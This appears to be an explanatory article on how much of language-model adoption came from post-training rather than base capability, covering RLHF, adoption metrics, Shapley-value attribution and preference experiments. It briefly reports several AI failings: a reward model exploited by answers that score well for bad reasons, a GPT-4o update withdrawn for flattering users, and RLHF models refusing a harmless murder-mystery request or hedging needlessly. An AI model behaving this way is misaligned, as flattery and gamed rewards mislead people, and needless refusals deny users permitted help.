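# How much of language model adoption came from post-training rather than base capability

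## What post-training changes in a language model

A language model is a program that estimates what text is likely to come next after the words it is given. Developers build one in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of web pages and books. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text someone gives it. The second stage, post-training, is all later training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model to carry out requests, and chat tuning, which uses dialogue to train it to act as an assistant over several turns. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives scores for them, and is updated to make high-scoring answers more likely.

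Most people have only used models that went through both stages, so it is hard to tell how much of the demand each stage created. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and it soon had a mass audience. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI do what its users want, said the same basic models had been available for almost a year through the company's paid API (application programming interface), which let developers connect their own software to the models. He said the team did not know what was driving ChatGPT's popularity. John Schulman, a cofounder, said that scores on standard benchmarks hardly differed between the models, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". The free web page may have made it more accessible, and training may have made it more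 usable.

### The moon landing example

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT, a set of models made by further training GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI had put on sale in 2020. It compared their responses to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with four more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT gave an answer that began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

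GPT-3's output is weak evidence of whether it had the facts. On the web, a line like that one could easily come from a list of exercises, in which case more exercises are a sensible prediction. Leike gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), that the model guesses at a pattern as if the request were text on a random web page. In its catalogue entry for *davinci-002*, a later base model, OpenAI told developers that such models "are not trained with instruction following" and pointed most customers to tuned ones.

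The moon landing example is a single case, chosen by the company that sells the model. A practised user could get more out of GPT-3 by writing text whose natural continuation was the answer, such as a few questions with their answers followed by a new question. When OpenAI (2020) launched the API, it described this as the way to "program" the model, with success that varied with the complexity of the task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 prompted in a similar way. Two members of the team each spent an hour looking for the opening text that best made GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team used the better result in its comparisons. Human judges still preferred InstructGPT. Without post-training, developers would have fallen back on this sort of prompting, so prompted GPT-3 is a fairer comparison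 than the unprompted model in the moon landing example.

OpenAI said the tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out through prompting alone. It reasoned that the procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pre-training, so it could teach the model little that was new. That is plausible for a 2022 model, but OpenAI inferred it from the amount of computation and data rather than by measuring what the model learned.

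### The original recipe

Ouyang and colleagues described a procedure with three steps. In the first, about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote example answers to prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, using about 13,000 prompts, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Many of the prompts came from customers trying out an early tuned model on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. For the very first version, the contractors had to make up prompts themselves, because customers did not often send plain instructions to GPT-3. People had adapted to the base model, so old GPT-3 logs are a poor guide to what they would have asked of a model that followed instructions.

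The second step replaces writing with judging. For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number. Its training minimises this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\;E\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

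Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $r_\theta$ is the score from a reward model with weights $\theta$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. $K$ is the number of answers ranked together, and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs they form, which is six for four answers and 36 for nine. $E$ is the average over the data. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the predicted probability is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other answer's. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

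In the third step the SFT model writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the weights to raise the score. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It needs a brake, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and a model trained hard against it will find answers that score well for bad reasons. So the quantity that training maximises includes a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

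$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the probability of an answer $y$ under the model in training divided by its probability under the SFT model. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the answer needs at least $2.3\beta$ in extra score to offset the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some ordinary pre-training text into the training of the version they called InstructGPT, because RLHF alone had lowered results on several public benchmarks.

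The brake is imperfect. In its launch announcement for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) admitted that the model was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. A more basic limit is that the contractors had to guess what customers meant by the prompts they had written. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. RLHF therefore moves a model towards what a few dozen paid judges like, which may differ from what paying customers like.

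For most of this period, the tuned models on sale were not trained with the full recipe. The first of them, from January 2021, had only supervised training. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected a widespread belief that the later text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were RLHF models. A reply to the post explained that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. Some of those outputs may have come from RLHF models, so RLHF may have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. The first model trained with reinforcement learning (PPO) was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*. Any API growth that came from post-training before that date was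 therefore mostly due to supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF.

OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT and added conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) still described supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers followed by reinforcement learning. But by then existing models wrote some of the answers, and the scores used in reinforcement learning came from many signals, including whether an answer was correct and whether users liked it.

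### Base capability, post-training, interface and terms of access

People often conflate four things that can change separately when they say that ChatGPT succeeded because of RLHF or because GPT-3.5 was good enough. Base capability is what a model can do with the best possible prompting after pre-training alone. Post-training then changes the model's weights. The interface is how people reach the model, such as through code or a chat window. The terms of access cover the price, who may sign up, what they may build, and how hard the company promotes the product.

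Chat causes the most confusion because it belongs under two of these headings. It includes both chat tuning, which is training, and the chat window, which is web design. A developer could put a chat window in front of a base model, but OpenAI changed the training and the interface at the same time.

| Date | Event | Base model | Post-training | Interface | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
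| June 2020 | API opens | GPT-3 | None | Text in, text out | Private beta, by application |
| January 2021 | First instruction-tuned models | GPT-3 | Supervised | Unchanged | Still by application |
| November 2021 | Waiting list ends | GPT-3 | Unchanged | Playground improved | Any developer in a supported country |
| January 2022 | Tuned models become the default | GPT-3 | Supervised, updated | Unchanged | Unchanged |
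| March 2022 | text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised | Can insert and edit text | Same price as before |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | RLHF with dialogue | Chat window | Free, open to the public |

OpenAI restricted access to its API at first. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that the API would be free for two months, but only for customers OpenAI judged qualified. OpenAI reviewed every application before it could go live and asked, among other things, how open-ended the product would be, because it thought free-form text generation was especially easy to misuse. A general chatbot is about as open-ended as a product can be, so the lack of a hit chatbot built on the API before ChatGPT is weak evidence that the public would not have wanted one. OpenAI had not pitched any of the earlier versions to the public either, as Heaven noted.

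January 2021 comes closest to a change in post-training alone, and November 2021 comes closest to a change in terms alone. The ChatGPT row differs from the row above it in three columns. The fourth column is not quite constant either, because GPT-3.5 was a family of models.

### Measures of adoption

Adoption here means use of language models. Counting users is the natural way to measure it, but a count gives someone who tries a model once the same weight as someone who uses it all day. Willison (2023) quotes a report that OpenAI staff had bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and the company's president announced a million within five days. One member of the ChatGPT team recalled to The Verge (2024) that about 10% of the early testers used it every day, and another remembered two friends who used it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

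The published counts for the API were of developers and were very coarse. In 2020 OpenAI reported tens of thousands of applications for access. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reported more than 300 apps and "tens of thousands" of developers as of March 2021. OpenAI (2021) again reported tens of thousands of developers when it dropped the waiting list that November. That phrase would fit whether use doubled or stayed flat after the first tuned models arrived, and it leaves out the people who used the apps.

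The amount of text generated reflects how intensively people use a model, but post-training distorts this measure directly by changing the length of responses. Scale AI gave identical summarising tasks to two models and found that text-davinci-003 wrote about 65% more than text-davinci-002. When asked for a single sentence, text-davinci-003 averaged 42 words and text-davinci-002 averaged 23. A company that switched from the older model to the newer one would have generated much more text from the same number of requests.

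Revenue shows that some people value the service enough to pay for it, but it excludes free use, and ChatGPT began as a free product. It also depends on price. OpenAI reported in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that it had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90% since December 2022 and was passing the savings on to API customers. If a price falls by 90%, use has to grow tenfold for revenue to return to its previous level.

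Default settings can also make usage data misleading. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) reports that in January 2022 the API was OpenAI's only commercial product and customers could still choose the original GPT-3. Changing the default switches every customer who never changes the setting, so a rise in the use of tuned models after that date would not by itself show that customers had chosen them.

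Retention, the share of new users still active after a set number of days, is a closer measure of lasting value, but it excludes people kept away by the price or the waiting list. Retention alone also cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the product around it. To do that, a company needs a live test that gives different users different versions of the model while keeping the interface and price the same. Companies run such tests, which can isolate the effect of post-training better than any of the counts above, but a good result may only mean that people enjoyed the answers for a while. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then in ChatGPT, partly because a small group of test users had liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout because it had made the model too flattering.

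## How to divide credit between two inputs that need each other

A live test can show how much use a company would lose by serving the same base model with worse post-training, but not what share of the use came from post-training. A similar test with a worse base model would also show a large loss, and the two losses could easily add up to more than the total use. This can happen with any two inputs that are worth far more together than apart, and more precise measurement does not solve it.

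### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They give the demand for four possible models, in millions of weekly users.

| | Without post-training | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak base model | 1 | 5 |
| Strong base model | 10 | 100 |

Demand rises by 99 million users, from 1 million for the weak untuned model to 100 million for the strong tuned one. The strong model would have only 10 million users without post-training, a loss of 90 million, and the tuned model would have only 5 million without base strength, a loss of 95 million. Treating these losses as shares of the gain would credit post-training with 91% of it and base strength with 96%.

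Post-training alone adds 4 to the weak model, and base strength alone adds 9 to the untuned one. Together, these account for only 13 of the 99. The other 86 appears only when a model has both post-training and a strong base. Economists call such inputs complements. An experiment can measure the 86 but cannot assign it to either input, so anyone who states a share has also chosen a rule for dividing it.

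Crediting each input with what it added when it arrived makes the split depend on the order of arrival. OpenAI had GPT-3 before it had a tuned version to sell, so base strength would get 9 and post-training would get 90. If developers had instead perfected tuning on weak models and scaled up later, post-training would get 4 and base strength 95. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes a similar problem with vaccination. In one case, a government builds expensive infrastructure that people do not use until a charity sends them reminders. In the other, the charity can already send reminders but has no reason to until the government builds the infrastructure. The two efforts and the result are the same in both cases, but it is tempting to credit whoever acted last.

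### Averaging over both orders

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, removes the dependence on history by averaging over every possible order. For an input $i$ it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of inputs and $n$ is how many there are. $S$ is a group of inputs already in place before $i$ arrives, and $v(S)$ is the demand with only that group. The square bracket is therefore what $i$ adds to the group. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$. With two inputs there are only two orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

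$$\phi_{\text{post-training}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(5-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100-10) = 47$$

$$\phi_{\text{base strength}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(10-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100-5) = 52$$

The two values add up to 99. Each input keeps what it adds alone and gets half of the 86.

Sempere lists four conditions that only this formula meets. The shares must add up to the total. Interchangeable inputs must get equal shares, and an input that never adds anything must get nothing. Finally, shares must add across separate gains, so that post-training's share of demand from students and programmers together equals its share from students plus its share from programmers.

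These conditions are sensible for partners dividing a profit, but less compelling for explaining why people use a product. The average gives the weak tuned model as much weight as the strong untuned one, even if no company would have sold the weak one. The average also depends on what counts as weak. If the starting point were no model at all, tuning alone would be worth nothing, and the values would be 45 for post-training and 55 for base strength.

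The result also depends on how finely someone divides the inputs. In a numerical version of the vaccination case, reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations. Sempere credits the charity with 250,000 of them if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. The same thing happens in the invented example if base strength is divided into computing power and data, and neither improves the model without the other. Post-training's value drops from 47 to about 33, the same as computing power and data each get, although the models and their users haven't changed. Dividing post-training into supervised fine-tuning and RLHF would instead raise its combined credit if both were necessary.

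The split also depends on whether growth is measured in users or in multiples. Base strength multiplies demand by 10 or 20 and post-training multiplies it by 5 or 10, depending on which is added first. Averaging the logarithms of those multiples gives base strength 58% of the growth, compared with 53% when the contributions are averaged in users. A claim that post-training deserves "about half" is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with a starting point, a list of inputs and a scale.

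### Removal, fair share and replacement

People who ask how much post-training mattered may want to know different things, and the same invented market gives them different answers.

| Question about post-training | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much demand would disappear without it? | 100 with it, 10 without it | 90 |
| What is its fair share of the gain? | Average over both orders | 47 |
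| How much demand would disappear if developers used the best substitute? | 100 with it, 70 with the substitute | 30 |

The loss of 90 assumes that developers would not have replaced the missing technique. In practice they would have used the best substitute, which might be careful prompting in place of post-training as a whole, or supervised fine-tuning alone in place of RLHF. If demand would have reached 70 with the substitute, the technique is responsible for only 30 of the 100. That is the relevant figure for deciding whether the technique was worth paying to develop.

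When two inputs are substitutes, the losses from removing each one can also add up to less than the value they produce together. Sempere gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either man had never lived, the world would still have had calculus, so the loss from removing either one is zero. The Shapley value gives each man half the credit, which may be fair, but it does not describe what would have happened without Newton.

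A substitute may also be just as good but arrive later. Suppose that without RLHF, demand would have stayed at 10 for a year, until developers found another way to reach 100. The loss is 90 a month for that year and zero afterwards. If the late substitute reached only 70, the loss would be 90 a month for the year and then 30 a month until something better arrived. The length of the delay then matters more than the size of the monthly loss, and people disagree about who else would have developed RLHF and how soon.

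A delay can hurt one developer more than it hurts the market as a whole. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model. A developer that reaches the market a year before its rivals could keep some customers after they catch up, even if total demand ends up the same.

The same standard has to apply to base strength. Comparing post-training's 30 with base strength's 95 would be misleading, because the 95 assumes that nobody else had a strong base model. If a rival's base model would have brought demand to 80, the loss from replacing base strength would be only 20.

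### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers often compare improvements by converting them into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, describe how to do this for techniques that developers apply after pre-training. Researchers apply the technique to a model trained with compute $C$ and measure the new score. They then estimate the compute $C'$ that a model would need to reach that score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$. A gain of 5 means that the technique improves the score as much as training with five times the compute would.

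*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, applies the idea to o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems in steps before answering. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's models to their benchmark scores, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, the likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much as it used.

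Measuring post-training by the increase in compute that would have the same effect puts it in the same unit as base strength, which is useful when the two improve different things. The measured gain still depends on the base model. Suppose that the strong model in the invented example took 100 times as much compute as the weak one, and that demand for untuned models keeps growing tenfold with every hundredfold increase in compute. Post-training raises demand for the strong model from 10 to 100, which would otherwise take 100 times the compute. The same post-training raises demand for the weak model from 1 to 5, which would otherwise take only 25 times the compute.

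The benefits of real techniques also vary with scale, at least in pre-training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. The choice of comparison can matter even more. They calculated that one series of hypothetical models would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers. These experiments used small models and did not test post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a reliable trend.

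Gains from separate techniques may also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several changes to small models, the total gain was 7.9, although multiplying the individual gains predicted 21.7. That is a reason for caution about Davidson and colleagues' estimate that InstructGPT's gain in human preference was more than 3,900. They multiplied a gain of 30 from supervised fine-tuning by a gain of 130 from RLHF, which assumes that the first gain would hold for untuned models far larger than GPT-3. They also found no gain on many language benchmarks and called the preference figure overly optimistic because RLHF trains directly for preference.

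The unit can't always be calculated. If demand for untuned models levelled off at 20 however large they became, no amount of compute would raise it to the tuned model's 100. Davidson and colleagues describe the same problem with benchmarks, where a very high gain may only mean that extra compute does little for that task.

### Thresholds of usefulness

The same gain in benchmark scores or human preference can raise demand by a little or a lot. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each potential customer has a reservation quality and pays only if the model is at least that good. An improvement then wins the customers whose reservation quality lies between the old quality and the new one. A small improvement can therefore raise demand more than a large one if more customers have a reservation quality within its range.

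Thresholds can also make two inputs need each other. Suppose a customer will adopt a model only if its quality reaches 10, and base strength provides 6 and post-training 5. Neither is enough alone, so removing either one loses the customer. If a later base model provides 10 without post-training, removing post-training no longer loses that customer, even though post-training is as good as before. Customers with harder tasks might still need both. A 2022 estimate of post-training's importance could therefore be correct for the models it described but wrong for later ones.

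Demirer and colleagues found that demand for intelligence varies widely between applications, which is more evidence against a single conversion rate. Their preliminary estimate of the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one, so a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%. By that estimate, if post-training lets a smaller model do the same work at half the price, use should roughly double and spending should change little. The estimate doesn't measure how many customers better answers would attract at the same price.

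### Evidence that would separate the inputs

The most direct evidence on post-training would come from offering the same base model with different tuning. In the invented example, that would show the difference between 10 and 100, and also between 70 and 100 if one version used the best substitute. Ouyang and colleagues made this kind of comparison between InstructGPT and prompted GPT-3, but they measured preference rather than demand.

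Applying the same tuning to different base models would measure the drop from 100 to 5 when base strength is removed. Neither comparison is enough to calculate the Shapley value, which requires all four numbers in the table. Companies have little reason to collect the numbers for weak models once they have strong ones, so the Shapley value is the hardest of the three answers to estimate.

Random assignment helps because people who choose one model may differ from people who choose another. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) used about 85,000 comparisons from LMArena, a public website where people vote between answers from two randomly chosen, anonymous models. Caoui estimated that the average user's benefit from the available models rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater model intelligence accounted for 61% of the rise (71% in coding), and tone,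 readability and formatting accounted for the rest.

Those figures don't separate the effects of base strength and post-training. Caoui counts reasoning as intelligence, although it comes partly from post-training, and answer length as style, although longer answers may also be more complete. LMArena assigns models at random, but the models differ in both their base and their tuning. To isolate tuning, a company would have to assign users at random to differently tuned versions of one base model and follow their use over time. Even that would miss people who join because a friend recommends the product, since the recommendation could reach users of every version.

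Launches rarely provide similar evidence because they usually change several things at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of answering arrived within the same few months. To estimate the effect of reasoning training on Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The newer model also wrote two to three times as much text, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Users who switched would have noticed longer waits as well as better answers.

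None of these comparisons can show how long a substitute would have taken to arrive. Estimating that delay requires evidence about what other developers were working on at the time and how close they were to making it work.

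## How strongly people prefer tuned answers

Preference is much easier to measure than demand. Researchers show judges two models' answers to the same prompt and calculate each model's win rate, which is how often judges prefer its answer. They can do this with two models that share a base and differ only in their tuning, a comparison that is hard to arrange with paying customers.

### The InstructGPT experiment

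Ouyang and colleagues tuned versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (or weights). In the main test, the contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). InstructGPT still won 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3 had a prompt the team had picked for it, with worked examples (a few-shot prompt). Contractors even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without the few-shot prompt, so on these requests tuning had a larger effect on preference than a hundredfold increase in size.

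People had reasons beyond politeness to prefer the large model. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising, InstructGPT models gave made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3 models. Contractors also found that InstructGPT more often followed explicit limits, such as a request for two paragraphs. The smallest InstructGPT model, however, did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods, even though people preferred its answers to those of a far larger model.

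Plain GPT-3 ranked last. A few-shot prompt clearly improved it, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved it further, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produced the best results. Mixing pre-training text into the reinforcement learning made little difference to preference. InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time. This is the most useful figure for judging RLHF on its own, because SFT was the obvious alternative and OpenAI was already selling models trained that way.

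Ouyang and colleagues also tuned separate copies of GPT-3 without customer data, using about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. Both collections consist of standard language tasks, such as classifying a review or answering a question about a passage, rewritten as instructions. InstructGPT beat the FLAN version 78% of the time and the T0 version 79%. Contractors rated both versions about as highly as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and below the SFT model, which was tuned on far fewer examples.

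The team's explanation is that researchers build public datasets around tasks a computer can grade, while API customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas. If so, the value came more from tuning on the kinds of requests customers made than from instruction tuning in general. A developer who tuned a model only on the public datasets would have gained little over one who wrote a good prompt.

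Tuning took far less computation than pre-training. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. Training the SFT model took 4.9 and training InstructGPT took 60, or about 0.1% and 1.6% of the pre-training figure. These amounts leave out the contractors' pay, but the team reported that data collection and experimental runs cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, tuning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. That conclusion applies to additional spending in 2022, when OpenAI had already pre-trained GPT-3, and the tuning was only worthwhile because of that earlier work.

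### How much of the gap prompting closes

GPT-3 lost 85% of comparisons without the few-shot prompt and 71% with it, but the difference of 14 points is not a good measure of what the prompt was worth. Moving from 50% to 64% is much easier than moving from 85% to 99%. Chess ratings deal with this by converting a win rate $p$ into a gap in points:

$$\text{gap} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 50% win rate gives a rating gap of zero, and ten wins for every loss give a gap of 400 points. On this scale, InstructGPT was about 301 points ahead of plain GPT-3 and 155 ahead of prompted GPT-3. If these gaps can be added, the prompt accounted for the other 146 points, or roughly half the gap between InstructGPT and plain GPT-3. The margins of error allow that share to be anything from under 30% to over 60%.

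If model A is 100 points ahead of model B, and B is 100 ahead of model C, ratings add up when judges' direct comparisons put A 200 points ahead of C. We can check this with the FLAN and T0 results. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the SFT model puts it 176 points ahead. The FLAN version won 29.8% of its comparisons with the SFT model, which puts it 149 points behind, and the T0 version won 26.8%.

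| Rival to InstructGPT | Gap by adding the two steps through the SFT model | Gap when compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 325 | 220 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 351 | 230 |

The rating gaps for the separate steps add up to about 50% more than the gap measured directly, and the margins of error are too small to explain the difference. The rating formula assumes that all answers lie on a single scale of quality, but a judge may prefer one answer for attempting the right task and another for its detail or tone.

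If the steps also add up to more than the whole for prompting, judges comparing prompted and plain GPT-3 directly would have put them more than 146 points apart. "Roughly half" is therefore a loose estimate and may be too low, but it still shows that prompting was a real but clearly inferior substitute for tuning in 2022.

### From preference to demand

The people judging the answers were not the customers, and they could not see where an answer would appear. In the final tests, OpenAI also told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks, though a customer might rank these differently. InstructGPT's answer to a question about what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin was that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this kind of hedging arose partly because they had told contractors to reward humility.

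InstructGPT might also have learned the tastes of the particular contractors who produced its training data. To test this, the team hired a separate group who had produced none of it, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the preference was not limited to the people who trained the model. But the new group came through the same hiring firms and was also paid for the work, so its members may have had more in common with the first group than with customers.

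The choice of prompts could have biased the test more seriously. Most came from people who had learned to write plain instructions for an early tuned model, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The sample also left out customers who were content with GPT-3. So the team repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The team's invented example of such a prompt begins "Baby name ideas for a boy", lists Alfred and Theo, and leaves the third line blank. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

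This check suggests that people who had learned to use a base model would also have preferred a tuned one. But both sets of prompts came from API customers, most of whom had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees and their contacts, so neither set shows what the general public would have asked for.

A win rate measures how often people prefer a model's answers but not by how much, so it is not a measure of purchases, even if it captures preference perfectly. A company that sorts customer messages into categories needs the right label. If GPT-3 already supplies it when given a few examples, the company gains nothing from a more polished answer, whatever the win rate. But someone who types a question into GPT-3 and gets four more questions back has no use for it at all, and an 85% win rate understates the difference for that person.

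Prompting also takes effort and adds text to every request, and the preference test measures neither. A developer can search for a good prompt once and use it for thousands of users, but a person with a single question probably won't search for one. Prompting may therefore have closed about half of the gap for developers, but much less of it for people using the model directly.

### How little tuning is enough

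OpenAI used tens of thousands of prompts, but later work suggests that far fewer can produce answers people like. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They selected 750 questions and answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves.

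Crowd workers then compared the result, called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged its answers equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, in 65% of cases. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. All four models had different base models from LIMA's, so the comparisons reflect differences in base capability as well as tuning.

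A fairer comparison used the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples. Judges tended to prefer LIMA, even though it was tuned on a fiftieth as much data. In a separate test on a smaller LLaMA model, Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT score the answers. The scores stopped improving as they increased the number of training examples up to sixteenfold, but training on more varied questions and better answers did raise them.

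From this they proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that tuning only teaches it which format to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a cheap tuning programme is the best substitute for an expensive one, and little would have been lost if RLHF had never been invented.

A small amount of tuning can make a model much better at conversation. LIMA was first tuned on 1,000 examples, none of them dialogues, and in ten live conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns, or about a third. With 30 dialogues added to its training data, it failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%.

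Zhou and colleagues also had hindsight, because they wrote their examples in the style of a helpful AI assistant in 2023, when millions of people had already used one. A developer in 2021 could have afforded 1,000 examples but would have known less about which ones to write. The team also warned that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky or hostile prompt could often produce a weak response.

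### Doing without tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to make base models answer like tuned ones without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three example exchanges before every question, about 670 words in all. GPT-4 graded most of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The base model Llama-2-70B scored 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 for Meta's RLHF version. With the much smaller Llama-2-7B, URIAL scored 4.33 and the RLHF version 4.47.

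People saw less difference than those scores suggest. Human judges compared 100 pairs of answers from the larger model and called 75% of the pairs ties. They preferred the URIAL answer in 16.5% of cases and the RLHF answer in 8.4%. In one example from Lin and colleagues, someone asked for a good twist for a murder mystery. The RLHF model refused, saying such stories could cause harm, while the prompted base model offered ten ideas. Part of URIAL's success may therefore be due to over-cautious tuning in 2023 rather than a limit on what tuning can do.

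The team also measured where a tuned model departs from its base. They had the tuned Llama-2-7B write an answer, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token (a word or part of a word). The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models disagreed mostly on tokens such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and near the beginning of the answer. They usually agreed on the facts.

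This is good evidence that the facts came from pre-training, but weaker evidence that tuning does little, because a few different words can decide whether someone gets an answer at all. At every step, the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had already written. In OpenAI's moon landing example, GPT-3 went wrong at the start, by writing more requests. If the text had already begun with "People went to the moon", GPT-3 might well have gone on to explain.

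URIAL is also a questionable stand-in for what developers could have done before tuned models existed, because Lin and colleagues needed a tuned model to learn how to write a good prompt for an untuned one. They modelled its examples on ChatGPT's answers, including the friendly opening and the numbered list, after noticing that people liked them.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI shared with them for research. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10.

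| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: tuned | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

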